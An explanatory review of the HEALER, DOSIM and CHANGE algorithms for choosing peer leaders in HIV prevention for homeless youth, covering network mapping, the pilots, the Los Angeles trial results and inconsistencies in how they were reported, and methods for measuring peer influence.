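HEALER removed that limit by splitting the network into as many parts as a session had places and picking one leader from each part. In simulations it ran about 100 times as fast as PSINET and reached about 70% more people, not counting the leaders. Staff could depart from its recommendations, and it planned the next session around whoever had actually come. HEALER needed a value for p. Staff at the first pilot site guessed about 0.5, and the researchers settled on 0.6, the middle of a range in which HEALER's simulated reach varied by only about 12%.

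DOSIM needs only a range for p. In his *Thesis Proposal*, Wilder (2018) describes it as a game in which one player chooses the leaders and an imaginary opponent picks the values of p that make the choice look worst. DOSIM searches for the choice that holds up best against this opponent. It also selects a substitute for each leader in case the leader doesn't come. But DOSIM still required a complete map and took hours on a high-performance computing system. Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2018), who introduced CHANGE in *End-to-End Influence Maximization in the Field*, wanted something a centre could run in minutes on a laptop.

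### Facebook friends and actual friends

The researchers had hoped to use Facebook to map the social network easily. An earlier survey had found that about 80% of homeless young people were active on Facebook, so HEALER came with an app that recorded a tie between any two people who had signed up and were Facebook friends.

Rice, Petering and colleagues (2016) describe the first attempt in *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders*. Of the 62 participants, five had no Facebook account and had to open one. Nine other young people declined to join the study, mainly because they didn't want to share their Facebook information. The researchers also watched who spent time with whom during the two weeks of recruitment and added those ties themselves.

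The pilots showed that Facebook was a poor proxy for ties at the centre. Some of the young people didn't use it, and many who did were not Facebook friends with the people they spent time with at the centre. An algorithm relying on this data may pick two leaders from the same circle of friends and none from another.

A project in Chicago ran into related problems. In *Using Partially-Observed Facebook Networks to Develop a Peer-Based HIV Prevention Intervention*, Khanna, Goodreau and colleagues (2018) report that only 298 of 618 young Black men who have sex with men provided usable Facebook data. These men had almost 183,000 Facebook friends outside the study, and the researchers couldn't see which of them knew one another. They selected the outsiders with the most ties to participants, filled in the missing ties with a statistical model, and checked whether this changed who would make a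 good leader.

How much the filled-in ties mattered depended on the selection rule. When they ranked people by how well connected their contacts were, 79% of the outsiders chosen with the filled-in ties were also chosen without them. When they looked for a set of people who would together be close to everyone else, which is more like influence maximisation, the overlap was only 35%. Nobody knows which list would have worked better, but a method that chooses leaders as a set can evidently be sensitive to guessed ties.

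Interviews also miss some ties. In a feasibility study with 72 young people, Wilder and colleagues compared three sources of information about social ties. The young people named 51 ties, staff listed 46 and researchers observed 23, but only eight of the 69 ties from staff and researchers were among those the young people had named. The team then ran a simulation in which all the extra ties were real but the software had no data on them. Leaders chosen from the self-reported ties alone still reached at least 87% as many people as leaders chosen using all the ties. This is reassuring, although the simulation could not include ties that all three sources had missed.

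### Interviewing one person in five

CHANGE relies on interviews with only about a fifth of the group. Social workers pick half of the interviewees at random and then interview one randomly chosen friend of each. The random half covers different parts of the network, while the friends tend to have more ties to report because of the friendship paradox. In the feasibility study, the average young person had 3.1 ties and a random friend had 4.6. Interviewees also name people who are not interviewed, so the map includes more than a fifth of the group.

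In simulations on three networks from real drop-in centres, CHANGE chose leaders using interviews with 12 people in each network, or 15% to 20% of the group. These leaders reached 70% to 88% as many people as leaders chosen with a complete map of the network.

The team already had a sampling method, ARISEN, with a theoretical guarantee that CHANGE's interviews lack. ARISEN assumes that the network consists of close-knit communities with few ties between them, and aims to place one leader in each of the largest communities. It starts from several random people and follows a chain from each, moving to a random friend at every step. A short chain mostly stays within one community, so ARISEN can estimate that community's size from the number of friends people report along the way. Because random starting points fall in large communities more often, ARISEN gives each candidate from a large community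 a smaller chance of becoming a leader. For networks that fit a standard model of communities, Wilder proves that the number of interviews needed grows no faster than (log n)⁶, where n is the number of people in the network. For very large networks, this is a tiny fraction of n.

But ARISEN was impractical, because each interview in a chain depends on the one before it. In the feasibility study, researchers could find only 53% of the contacts young people named. They found at least one contact for 80% or more of those who named anyone, which is enough for CHANGE because it goes only one step from each random person. Chains of five to ten people are much more likely to break. If each step succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others, a chain of five steps succeeds about a third of the time, and a chain of ten about one time in ten. The proof is also of little use at this scale,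 since (log n)⁶ is almost 16,000 for 150 people, using natural logarithms.

Wilder and colleagues conclude from this that, in general, the software can do calculations of any complexity, provided that the steps people must carry out are simple and still work when something goes wrong.

### Choosing leaders without knowing p

With the partial map in hand, CHANGE looks for the group S of at most k people that solves

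max over S of [ min over p of f(S, p) / OPT(p) ].

Here f(S, p) is the expected reach of S at a given p, and OPT(p) is the most that any group of at most k people could reach at the same p. The ratio is the share of the achievable reach that S attains. The software finds each group's lowest share across the values of p, then looks for the group whose lowest share is highest. In the trial, it considered a grid of values of p from 0 to 1.

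The nine-person network, in which Ana and Ben share their contacts and Gia has different ones, shows why dividing by OPT(p) matters. The table gives the expected reach of two pairs, with the share of the best possible reach in brackets.

| p | Ana and Ben | Ana and Gia |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.76 (100%) | 2.65 (96%) |
| 0.5 | 5.00 (80%) | 6.26 (100%) |
| 0.9 | 5.96 (68%) | 8.76 (100%) |

The max-min rule compares each pair's reach with the best possible reach at each p, and picks the pair whose lowest ratio is highest. It picks Ana and Gia, whose ratio falls only to 96% at worst, while Ana and Ben's falls to 68%. If an organiser instead maximised worst-case reach, the choice would depend only on p = 0.1, where every pair reaches the fewest people. Ana and Ben would be chosen because they reach about a tenth of a person more there, but if p were really 0.9, this choice would reach 2.8 fewer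 people.

For objectives of this kind, finding a single group that comes within any guaranteed fraction of the best worst-case value is NP-hard in general. CHANGE therefore solves an easier problem, in which it can choose the group by lottery and only the average ratio has to be high for every p. In the example, a lottery that picks Ana and Ben one time in nine, and Ana and Gia otherwise, raises the worst-case average from 96.0% to about 96.5%, because Ana and Ben do better than Ana and Gia when p is low.

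There are too many possible groups to store a probability for each, so the software stores each person's chance of becoming a leader and adjusts these chances step by step to raise the worst-case ratio. It then uses the adjusted chances to draw groups. The method is guaranteed to achieve at least (1 − 1/e)², or about 40%, of the worst-case average that the best lottery would achieve. One factor of 1 − 1/e arises because the software only approximately solves the problem of setting the individual chances. The other arises because separate chances for each person can't express a rule such as "Ana or Ben, but never both". Extra steps can raise the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, but the team found no practical need for them.

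This guarantee covers the average over many draws, but a centre trains only one group. In practice the software draws several groups and keeps the best. In the team's tests, that group did about as well as the lottery's average or better. The guarantee also assumes that the partial map is the whole network, so it doesn't cover people whom no interviewee mentioned.

This machinery may matter less than it seems. The version of CHANGE in the 2018 pilot used a simpler rule. It made a plan for each of ten values of p, tested each plan against all ten values, and kept the value whose plan had the best worst-case result. On two real networks the rule chose p = 0.2, and the resulting plan reached at least 89% of the best value on one and 93% on the other, whatever the true p. Even in the worst mismatch that Wilder and colleagues list, where the plan assumed p = 0.01 but the true value was 0.2, the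 plan reached 81% of the best value. At low p the best leaders were close together in the core of the network, and at high p more of them were at the edges, much as Gia replaces Ben in the example. But most of the achievable reach was in the core, where every plan placed several leaders.

### Planning for people who don't come

CHANGE assumes that each person invited comes to the training with probability 0.5, independently of the others. This fits the first pilot, in which HEALER selected 24 young people, staff managed to contact 16, and 11 took part. Only one of those contacted declined.

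Absences can change who is worth inviting. In the nine-person network with p = 0.5, Ana and Gia are the best pair if both are sure to come. If each invitee comes only half the time, inviting Ana and Gia reaches 3.13 people on average, while inviting Ana and Ben reaches 3.38. Ben is useful as a substitute when Ana is absent because he can reach most of the people she would have reached.

Inviting people one at a time works better still. If the organiser invites Ana first, then Gia if Ana comes and Ben if she doesn't, the average rises to 3.70. CHANGE applies the same idea to small groups. After each session it records who came, treats those people as leaders, and solves the max-min problem again for the next group. Wilder and colleagues prove that when p is known, the round-by-round planning in their pilot version achieves at least (e − 1)/(2e − 1), about 39%, of what the best possible plan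 of this kind would.

A centre could also choose twice as many candidates as it needs and train the first to accept. Yadav shows that this can produce a poor group, because the best set of eight people might not contain a good set of four. Attendance may also be worse than CHANGE assumes. In a later field test by Yadav and his colleagues, 14 of 18 invitations failed.

### What the pilots found

The first pilot, in 2016, tested HEALER at Safe Place for Youth, a drop-in centre in Los Angeles. The leaders attended a six-hour training and seven weekly follow-up sessions, and focused on promoting regular HIV testing. The share of participants who had taken a test in the past six months rose from 57.9% at the start to 82.4% after one month, and was 76.3% after three. Rice and colleagues base these figures on the 38 people with complete follow-up, so the rise over three months was seven people,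 from 22 to 29. The share reporting unprotected sex changed little, from 63.9% to 65.8%.

The pilot had no comparison group, and clients could already get tested at the centre's mobile unit. Repeated questions about HIV may also have prompted some of them to get tested, a possibility Rice and colleagues wanted to examine with a control group. As in the five-country trial, behaviour might have changed as much without peer leaders. The rise in testing is therefore weak evidence that the leaders influenced clients, and even weaker evidence for HEALER's method of choosing them.

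Six months later the team repeated the programme with 55 other young people and chose the 11 leaders by popularity (degree). *Piloting the use of artificial intelligence to enhance HIV prevention interventions* (Rice, Yoshioka-Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) compares the two groups, 117 people in all. After three months, HIV testing had risen by 18.8% in the HEALER group and 8.1% in the popularity group. Condom use during anal sex rose by 12.1% in the HEALER group and 3.3% in the popularity group, and condom use during vaginal sex rose by 29.2% and 23.7% respectively. Only 70 people remained by then, about 35 per group, so the difference in testing comes to three or four people. The gains in condom use are hard to reconcile with the earlier report on the HEALER group, which found no change in unprotected sex overall.

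The team also piloted DOSIM, and later CHANGE, with separate groups. In each pilot they asked participants who were not leaders whether a leader had given them information about HIV. For the first three pilots, Yadav also counts how many of the people who had heard from a leader and had not recently been tested for HIV took a test within the month.

| How the team chose leaders | Participants | Non-leaders who heard from a leader | Previously untested people who heard and then took a test |
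|---|---|---|---|
| HEALER | 62 | about 70% | 37% |
| DOSIM | 56 | about 70% | 25% |
| Highest degree | 55 | about 27% | 0% |
| CHANGE | 64 | 80% | not reported |

Yadav offers a plausible explanation for the large gap between 70% and 27%. In the popularity pilot, 21% of all ties were between two leaders, who had nothing new to tell each other. The figure was 8% for HEALER and 4% for DOSIM. The popular leaders also came from only some of the network's communities, while HEALER chose a leader from every community at every session.

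But each method was tried with only one group of young people, so more talkative leaders or a closer circle of friends in one group could have produced the same result. Yadav tried to rule this out by simulating all three methods on the network from the popularity pilot. In the simulation, HEALER and DOSIM still reached 53% and 76% more people than choosing by degree. An unusual network is therefore an unlikely explanation if messages spread as the simulation assumes, but the leaders themselves may still have differed. The zero in the last column is even weaker evidence, because at most nine people in the popularity pilot had heard from a leader, and some of them had already been tested.

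The CHANGE pilot showed that the system could work with far less information. Social workers interviewed 12 of the 64 participants to map the network, and CHANGE then chose ten leaders over three rounds. A month later the team could survey only 34 people. The margin of error around 80% is about 13 percentage points either way if none of the 34 was a leader, and larger if any were. The true figure may well be lower, since people who still came to the centre after a month were easier to survey and probably more likely to have met a leader. Wilder and colleagues do not claim that CHANGE did better than HEALER or DOSIM.

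### How the message travelled

Since all the systems rely on a model of how messages spread, the team checked the model against the pilots. In *Activating the "Breakfast Club"*, Hu, Wilder and colleagues (2017) looked at which people had heard from a leader in the HEALER, DOSIM and popularity pilots. The table gives totals across the three groups.

| Recorded connection to a leader | People | Heard from a leader |
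|---|---|---|
| Direct tie | 39 | 25 (64%) |
| Only through other people | 21 | 10 (48%) |
| No path at all | 25 | 17 (68%) |

Under the independent cascade, people with no path to a leader can't receive the message. Yet people without such a path heard from leaders about as often as the leaders' own contacts did. In the HEALER pilot, the cascade would need a transmission probability p of about 0.84 to match the total number reached. At that value, nearly all the leaders' direct contacts should have heard from them, but only 71% had.

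Hu and colleagues conclude that leaders talk to people who are not their friends. They propose a new model in which each leader approaches a number of people, preferring those nearby in the network, and approaches fewer if many of the leaders already know one another. They measure accuracy as the chance that a model ranks someone who heard the message above someone who didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The new model scored between 0.61 and 0.77 in the three pilots, while the independent cascade and linear threshold models both scored below 0.5. However, the new model was tested on the same three small groups that had inspired it, so it still needs a test on new data.

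Gaps in the recorded networks may also be a cause. The networks came from Facebook and field observation, and the feasibility study later showed that any single source misses many ties. Another, simpler explanation in the HEALER pilot is that the organisers had put all participants in a private Facebook group and asked the leaders to focus on its members, whether or not they were friends. If leaders mostly follow such instructions, their position in the network matters less than the software assumes.

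Yadav had found that a cascade with p = 0.6 gave roughly the right total reach in two of the three pilots, and took this as support for the model. Hu and colleagues show that a suitable choice of p can reproduce any total, so a match is not evidence of how the message spread. They also show that the choice of model may matter little for picking leaders. On three test networks, leaders chosen under one model reached more than 90% of the largest possible number of people under each of the others, partly because leaders from different parts of the network do well under all the models. CHANGE, which kept the independent cascade model for the trial, could therefore choose good leaders even though its model gets the path of the message wrong.

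### From hearing to acting

CHANGE maximises the number of people informed, not the number who change their behaviour, and the first pilots suggest that the gap between the two can be large. Even in the HEALER group, most of the previously untested people who heard from a leader had not taken a test a month later.

The objective also counts everyone equally. At the start of the HEALER pilot, 22 of the 38 people with complete follow-up had already taken a test in the past six months. Reaching one of them adds as much to f as reaching one of the other 16, although people who haven't tested recently have more room to change their behaviour in response to a message about testing. A version that gave more weight to people at higher risk would still have diminishing returns, but someone would first have to collect data on risk and choose the weights.

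The pilots mostly measured whether people had heard from a leader and whether they took a test. The full trial's main outcomes were anal and vaginal sex without a condom, which depend on a partner's choices as well as what a friend has said.

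## The Los Angeles trial and its results

Between September 2016 and October 2018, the Los Angeles team tested whether young people at drop-in centres change their behaviour more when CHANGE picks the peer leaders. *A Peer-Led, Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Social Network Intervention to Prevent HIV Among Youth* (Rice, Wilder and colleagues, 2021) reports the main results. The team recruited 713 people aged 16 to 24 and compared three groups. CHANGE picked the leaders in the AI arm, the researchers picked the people with the most connections in the network in the popularity arm, and the observation arm had no leaders.

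### Nine groups at three centres

Each of three drop-in centres hosted each arm once, with six months between rounds, which produced nine separate networks. The team included each person only in the first round they joined.

| Centre | AI arm | Popularity arm | Observation arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Friend's Place | 64 | 74 | 90 |
| Youth Center on Highland | 96 | 81 | 80 |
| Safe Place for Youth | 93 | 54 | 81 |
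| Total | 253 | 209 | 251 |

The trial arm a person joined depended on when they came to the centre. Rice and colleagues therefore call the trial quasi-experimental, a design that limits what it can show about cause and effect. They could not randomise individuals within a network, because a leader's message might reach anyone there. The arms also differed at the start. In the AI arm, 47% of people identified as lesbian, gay, bisexual or another minority orientation, compared with 45% in the observation arm and 35% in the popularity arm. The statistical models adjust for sexual orientation and several other characteristics, including race, housing and which centre people used.

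People in the observation arm received the centres' usual HIV services, which were free condoms and weekly visits from a mobile testing unit. They also took the same surveys as everyone else.

Interviewers asked every participant in all nine groups about their friends at the centre. Ranking people by degree in the popularity arm required everyone's answers. According to the journal article, CHANGE used interviews with only about a fifth of each group. Even if the two methods performed equally well, CHANGE would have an advantage, because a centre could get the same result with far less interviewing.

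### What the leaders did

Leaders in the AI and popularity arms received the same training. Over three weeks, two or three facilitators from social work trained them in groups of up to five. The training took about four hours and covered the leaders' mission, sexual health, HIV prevention, communication, leadership and self-care. The facilitators lectured little and made much use of discussion, games and role play. They asked leaders to promote regular HIV testing and condom use to their friends, especially those at the centre, and to do so in person where possible.

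Seven weekly half-hour check-ins followed. According to the 2020 preprint by Rice and colleagues, the facilitators praised conversations that had gone well, helped leaders to improve the next ones and set goals for the week, much as Kelly's model recommends. Leaders who couldn't come in person could check in by phone or text. About 91% checked in at least once, and the most common number was four. Leaders received $60 for the training and $20 for each check-in.

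Participants filled in a survey at the start, after one month and after three months. The team reached 472 at one month and 415 at three, and 180 (a quarter of the total) missed both follow-ups. Dropout was heaviest in the popularity arm, where 52% answered the questions about condoms at three months, compared with 61% in each of the other arms. People who missed both follow-ups tended to know less about HIV at the start and to have used the centre less often and for a shorter time. The follow-up results therefore best describe the centre's more established clients, who probably also had the most chances to meet a leader.

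### Condom use

The main outcomes were anal and vaginal sex without a condom. Participants listed up to five partners from the past month and reported whether they had used a condom the last time they had sex with each one. Those who had gone without a condom with at least one partner counted as having had condomless sex. Those with no partners that month counted as not having had it, so a fall in these figures can mean more condom use or less sex.

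The percentages in this table come from the counts in the journal article. The last column is the change from the start to month three, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Arm | Start | One month | Three months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anal sex without a condom | AI | 27.3% | 18.1% | 17.5% | −9.7 |
| | Popularity | 33.7% | 34.7% | 24.1% | −9.6 |
| | Observation | 21.5% | 21.0% | 23.7% | +2.2 |
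| Vaginal sex without a condom | AI | 35.6% | 29.8% | 20.1% | −15.4 |
| | Popularity | 42.2% | 42.7% | 31.5% | −10.8 |
| | Observation | 46.2% | 35.2% | 40.1% | −6.1 |
| HIV test in the past six months | AI | 74.4% | 81.9% | 75.0% | +0.6 |
| | Popularity | 67.1% | 80.2% | 73.8% | +6.7 |
| | Observation | 72.7% | 81.0% | 82.6% | +9.9 |

By the end, the anal sex measure had improved by almost the same amount in the two arms with leaders. Among the 154 people in the AI arm who answered at three months, a fall of 9.7 percentage points amounts to 15 people.

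These raw changes do not account for differences between the arms or for the many people surveyed at the start who were missing later. The researchers therefore used generalised estimating equations, a form of regression for repeated answers from the same people. The important figure is an odds ratio, the change over time in the odds of an outcome in one arm divided by the change in the observation arm. For anal sex without a condom, Rice and colleagues report in their preprint an odds ratio of 0.69 for the AI arm, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.98. For the popularity arm it is 0.80 (0.55 to 1.17), which is not statistically significant because the interval includes 1.

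The estimate of 0.69 probably applies to each step between surveys, not to the whole three months. In the raw counts, the odds fell to 0.57 times their starting value in the AI arm and rose to 1.13 times in the observation arm. The ratio of these two figures is 0.50. Split over two equal steps, that is about 0.71 per step, which is close to the model's estimate.

Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues conclude in *Clinical Trial of an AI-Augmented Intervention for HIV Prevention in Youth* (2021), the published version of their 2020 paper, that people in the AI arm significantly reduced key risk behaviours while those in the other arms did not. Over the full three months, however, the trial gives some evidence that AI-chosen leaders do better than no leaders, but very little that they do better than popular ones. Both ratios compare an arm with leaders to the observation arm. One interval ends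 just below 1 and the other extends somewhat above it, but the estimates, 0.69 and 0.80, are close together and their intervals mostly overlap.

To check whether the leaders alone produced the change, Rice and colleagues added terms to the model for being a leader and for how leaders changed over time. The AI arm's ratio barely changed, to 0.67 (0.46 to 0.95), which is the source of their reported 33% reduction in the odds. They take this as a sign that the improvement came from people who were not leaders, which is the aim of such a programme. But the leaders improved no faster than the others on this outcome, with a ratio of 1.17 (0.73 to 1.89). It would be odd if four hours of training and weeks of support had less effect on the people who received them than on their friends, but the interval is wide enough that leaders may have improved faster.

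The evidence on vaginal sex is weaker. With leaders modelled separately, the ratio was 0.75 (0.55 to 1.03) for the AI arm and 0.85 (0.60 to 1.22) for the popularity arm. The journal article also reports a significant difference between the AI and observation arms from month one to month three, with a ratio of 0.39 (0.19 to 0.79). That comparison starts when the observation arm's rate was at its lowest, having dropped by 11 points in the first month without any leaders, while the AI arm's had dropped by 6. Part of the later difference comes from the observation arm's rate rising again.

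### The case for speed

The AI and popularity arms differed most clearly at month one. By then the share reporting anal sex without a condom had fallen by 9 percentage points in the AI arm and risen by 1 in the popularity arm. Comparing these two changes directly, Rice and colleagues find an odds ratio of 0.43 (0.19 to 0.97). All of the popularity arm's improvement came between the first and third months.

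They argue that this head start is valuable because fewer infections occur if people adopt safer behaviour sooner. Many clients of a drop-in centre will also have left before a three-month programme ends, so a slow message never reaches them. They explain that popular people's friends overlap, so a message that starts with popular people may still get through the whole network, but more slowly.

If the difference is real, it matters a good deal. Assuming that the rates moved in a straight line from one survey to the next, the AI arm had about 23 fewer person-months (one person for one month) with condomless anal sex per 100 people than if its starting rate had continued. The popularity arm had about 8 fewer, even though both arms finished with the same reduction.

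Yet the comparison is fragile, because the upper end of its interval almost reaches 1 and the researchers made it after the fact. With two sexual outcomes, two periods between surveys and three pairs of arms, they had 12 such comparisons to choose from. The article reports two of them, both significant. If the 12 were independent and the arms did not differ, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 46%.

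The timing is also surprisingly tight. Bringing in all the leaders took three weeks, so the last group had probably been active for only a week or two when the first follow-up began, and most of the check-ins were still to come. Vaginal sex without a condom also followed a different course in the AI arm, improving mostly after month one. A message that spread faster should presumably have affected both behaviours.

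In the journal article, at least, CHANGE's objective has no time limit, so the algorithm wasn't optimising for speed either. Leaders spread across a network may well reach people sooner, but the trial didn't track when each person first heard from a leader.

### Knowledge and conversation

A six-question quiz tested what participants knew about HIV, for example whether it can spread through saliva. In the AI arm, the average score rose from 58% to 69% after a month and then fell to 65%. The corresponding scores were 56%, 64% and 63% in the popularity arm and 57%, 63% and 59% in the observation arm. Each question accounts for about 17 percentage points, so even the largest gain was less than one more correct answer per person. Some of the rise probably came from taking the same quiz again, since scores also rose in the observation arm, which had no leaders.

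In the first model, HIV knowledge grew significantly faster in both arms with leaders than in the observation arm. Once Rice and colleagues modelled leaders separately, the advantage of both arms shrank and was no longer significant. The leaders' scores rose by about 11 points more per survey than other people's. The training taught the leaders, but there is little sign that they passed much of this knowledge on.

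*Effects of a Three-Group Social Network Intervention on Sexual Health Conversations* (DiGuiseppi, Davis and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of the same data, examined how many people participants said they had talked to about HIV, HIV testing, condoms and PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. The number rose in both arms with leaders and stayed flat in the observation arm. The estimated growth was larger in the popularity arm (0.40) than in the AI arm (0.22), but the difference was not significant.

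This fits poorly with the idea that CHANGE does better because its leaders spread the message more widely, but it doesn't rule that idea out. Popular leaders who mostly talk to each other can raise the number of conversations without reaching anyone new. A direct test would compare the share of people in each arm who heard from a leader, which was 80% in CHANGE's pilot. Rice and colleagues do not include this measure among the trial's outcomes.

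DiGuiseppi and colleagues also found that the extra conversations accounted for part of the gain in knowledge but not for the change in condom use. The trial's main finding therefore has no demonstrated mechanism. People in the AI arm who were not leaders reported less anal sex without a condom, but they had learned little more about HIV than people in the observation arm. Leaders may still have changed what their friends saw as normal, as the theory behind these programmes predicts, but none of the trial's main outcomes measured that.

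### HIV testing

Leaders were also supposed to get their friends tested, but the trial found no benefit for testing. The share who had taken a test in the past six months rose by almost 10 points in the observation arm, about 7 in the popularity arm and less than 1 in the AI arm. In the preprint's first model, the ratio is 0.81 (0.58 to 1.12) for the AI arm and 0.99 (0.64 to 1.53) for the popularity arm. A ratio below 1 means that the odds of having been tested grew more slowly than without leaders.

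With leaders modelled separately, the AI arm's ratio for testing drops to 0.73 (0.52 to 1.03). Leaders got tested more over time, with a ratio of 1.82 (1.07 to 3.09), and their tests had partly hidden how little testing rose among everyone else. The 0.73 is about as unfavourable as the result for vaginal sex is favourable, where the ratio was 0.75 and the interval nearly the same. In the text of the journal article, Rice and colleagues describe the vaginal sex result as marginally significant, but on testing they report only the improvement among leaders. The unfavourable estimate for the AI arm appears only in a table. They discuss it in the preprint and note that it points in the opposite direction.

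Chance could easily produce a ratio of 0.73, so the result does not show that AI-chosen leaders discouraged testing. About seven in ten participants had already been tested when they joined, which left limited room for improvement. The measure is also slow to respond because it counts any test in the previous six months. Someone who took a test a month before joining would still count as tested at month three, whether or not a leader had spoken to them.

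In the preprint, Rice and colleagues suggest that the surveys themselves may have prompted people to get tested, at least at centres where tests were easy to get. Testing in the observation arm rose by 8 points within a month, which supports this suggestion. That rise also adds to the doubts about the increase in testing in the HEALER pilot, which had no comparison group.

### Where the published accounts disagree

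The preprint, the journal article and the computer science paper describe the same trial but differ in places. The largest discrepancy is in the main outcome, anal sex without a condom. Rice and colleagues give percentages in the preprint's abstract that don't match the counts in the preprint's table, and those counts are the same as the journal article's.

| Arm | Abstract of the preprint (start, one month, three months) | Table in the preprint and the journal article |
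|---|---|---|
| AI | 24.0%, 16.8%, 14.0% | 27.3%, 18.1%, 17.5% |
| Popularity | 38.5%, 36.9%, 29.5% | 33.7%, 34.7%, 24.1% |
| Observation | 21.4%, 20.9%, 23.5% | 21.5%, 21.0%, 23.7% |

The abstract also refers to 714 participants instead of 713. Adding one person to each total in the observation arm reproduces the abstract's percentages for that arm exactly, so these figures probably come from an earlier version of the data. One person can't explain the differences in the other two arms, which reach 5 points or more. The abstract's three-month rates, 14.0% in the AI arm and 29.5% in the popularity arm, make the AI arm look much safer, but the counts give 17.5% and 24.1%. The same figures appeared again in January 2021 in a conference abstract, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Network-Based, HIV Prevention for Youth Experiencing Homelessness* (Rice, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2021).

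The reported strength of the evidence also varies. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. In the abstract of the journal article, Rice and colleagues give p < 0.001 for the difference between the AI and observation arms on anal sex. In the table, the p-value is 0.03, which is consistent with the interval from 0.46 to 0.95. They also report a significant fall over time in the abstract (p < 0.001), but the table's estimate for time is a ratio of 1.05 with a p-value of 0.72. That estimate describes only the observation arm, so the claim in the abstract may come from a different model. A different model seems less likely to explain the difference between 0.03 and less than 0.001.

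The description of the leaders' task also changes slightly, from promoting HIV testing and condom use in the preprint's abstract to promoting HIV knowledge and condom use in the journal abstract, although the journal article's main text still includes promoting regular testing. Someone who reads only the journal abstract would not learn that testing was one of the programme's goals, or that it did not improve relative to the observation arm.

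Reports also differ on how many leaders the team trained. Both papers by Rice and colleagues put the share at 20% of each group, while Wilder and colleagues put it at about 15%. The journal article seems to describe three training sessions per group with at most five places each, which would limit each group to 15 leaders. That is 20% of a group of 74, but only 16% of each of the two largest groups in the AI arm. The lower figure is therefore more plausible for that arm. If the team trained a larger share of the popularity arm, the comparison was slightly biased against CHANGE.

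The preprint describes the question used to map the network in two ways. In one description, interviewers asked participants who their friends at the centre were. In the other, staff asked participants whom they talked to regularly there. The two questions could identify different ties, and so lead to different leaders being chosen.

### The first popularity group

According to the preprint by Rice and colleagues, the first popularity group, with 54 people, answered a different question about condoms from the other eight groups, which affects the comparison. Its members reported how often they had used condoms over the past month, and those who had anal sex and used condoms less than about 90% of the time were counted as having had condomless anal sex. In the other groups, the measure covered only the last encounter with each partner. Someone who had skipped a condom early in the month but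 used one since could therefore be counted in the first popularity group but not in the others.

The team also has no housing data for these 54 people. Yet the table of participants' characteristics lists exactly 54 people in the popularity arm as unsheltered and the other 155 as living in shelters or unstable housing. In each of the other arms, at least 40% of participants were unsheltered. The researchers seem to have counted people with missing data as unsheltered. Because the models adjust for housing, such an error could also affect the estimates, but the published tables don't show by how much.

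This group may be the popularity pilot of 2016. *Influence Maximization in the Field* (Yadav, Wilder and colleagues, 2017) describes that pilot as the last of three that the team ran over seven months from spring 2016, so it took place around the time the trial started. It had 55 participants, and about 36 of them took the survey after one month. In the trial's popularity arm, 36 more people answered the questions about condoms at one month than took the knowledge quiz, which the first group seems to have skipped. Similarly, the AI arm at My Friend's Place had 64 members, as did the CHANGE pilot.

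The papers do not state that either pilot was part of the trial, and the matching numbers could be a coincidence. If the groups overlap, the trial is not a fully independent check on the pilots, because two of its nine groups had already provided some of the evidence in favour of CHANGE. The CHANGE pilot trained 10 of its 64 participants (15.6%) as leaders, which would also fit the lower of the two figures for the share trained.

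### Use after the trial

Rice and colleagues say in the journal article that they intend to put the algorithm online, free for any community agency, but that agencies may need more research on how to introduce it. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the trial and no report of a centre using CHANGE outside the team's own studies. The project's web page, *Have You Heard?*, from the USC Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society, describes the HEALER pilot and the three-year study but no later use. It gives the number of young people surveyed as 865 but does not explain how this relates to the 713 in the trial.

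## Measuring influence between people, and what the trial can prove

In an ordinary drug trial, researchers assume that a patient's outcome depends only on what that patient takes. Peer-led programmes are designed to break this assumption, because training one person is supposed to change what others do. Statisticians call the effect of one person's treatment on another person's outcome interference.

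Suppose a drop-in centre randomly picks 20 of its 100 clients, trains them as leaders and compares them with the other 80 three months later. Without the programme, 40% of each group would have had sex without a condom. With it, 30% of the leaders and 32% of the others did. The groups differ by only 2 percentage points, although the programme lowered the leaders' rate by 10 points and the others' by 8. The more the leaders influence their friends in the other group, the more this comparison underestimates the programme's effect.

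Without interference, a person has two possible outcomes, one with training and one without. Interference means the outcome can also depend on who else gets trained. In the nine-person network of Ana, Ben and Gia, there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to choose who gets trained, and Ana could have a different outcome under each. Researchers see only one of these outcomes. To learn anything, they have to keep groups of people apart or make assumptions about whose training affects whom.

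### Influence and resemblance

Comparing people whose friends take HIV tests with people whose friends don't can't replace the experiment. The first group may test more often even without any influence between friends, because people tend to befriend others like themselves (homophily). Suppose half of a centre's clients are cautious and 60% of them take a test, while only 20% of the other half do. Suppose also that four out of five friendships link people of the same kind, and that friends don't influence each other's decision to test. Then 46% of people whose friend took a test will also take one, compared with 36% of people whose friend did not.

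Shared surroundings have the same effect. Two friends may both take a test because the same van parks outside the centre they both use. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but they rarely have a good measure of how cautious people are or of everything that happens at a centre. The Los Angeles pilots have this weakness when they count the people who heard from a leader and then took a test, because someone who already meant to get tested may be more willing to talk to a leader about HIV.

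Comparisons between whole communities can mislead in the same way. Chin, Eckles and Ugander (2020), in *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks*, discuss work by Banerjee and colleagues, who found that a microfinance product spread further in Indian villages where the leaders who first heard about it were more central in the network. Nobody had assigned those leaders at random, so the villages may have differed in other ways that helped the product spread.

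A lottery removes this problem. If one of two people is picked at random for training, their two groups of friends should be alike on average, so any later difference between the groups must come from the training or luck.

### Lotteries for whole groups

A trial can allow for interference by using a lottery to assign whole villages, schools or centres to a programme and comparing them with others. Influence can then spread within each group without biasing the comparison, provided that few ties cross between groups.

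This design needs many groups. People in the same village share friends, shops and rumours, so surveying more of them adds less information than surveying people in another village. Chin and colleagues cite a trial by Kim and colleagues that included 5,773 people in 32 Honduran villages, but may have had an effective sample size as small as 32.

### Sorting people by exposure

Researchers who have to work within a single network can use exposure mapping, which assumes that only a few features of other people's training matter. *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference* (Weinstein and Nevo, 2026) mainly uses a version in which a person counts as exposed if at least one of their contacts received training. Each person then has only four possible outcomes, one for each combination of trained or not and exposed or not. The paper also describes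 a finer version that separates people with zero, one, and two or more trained contacts, which would suit a complex contagion better.

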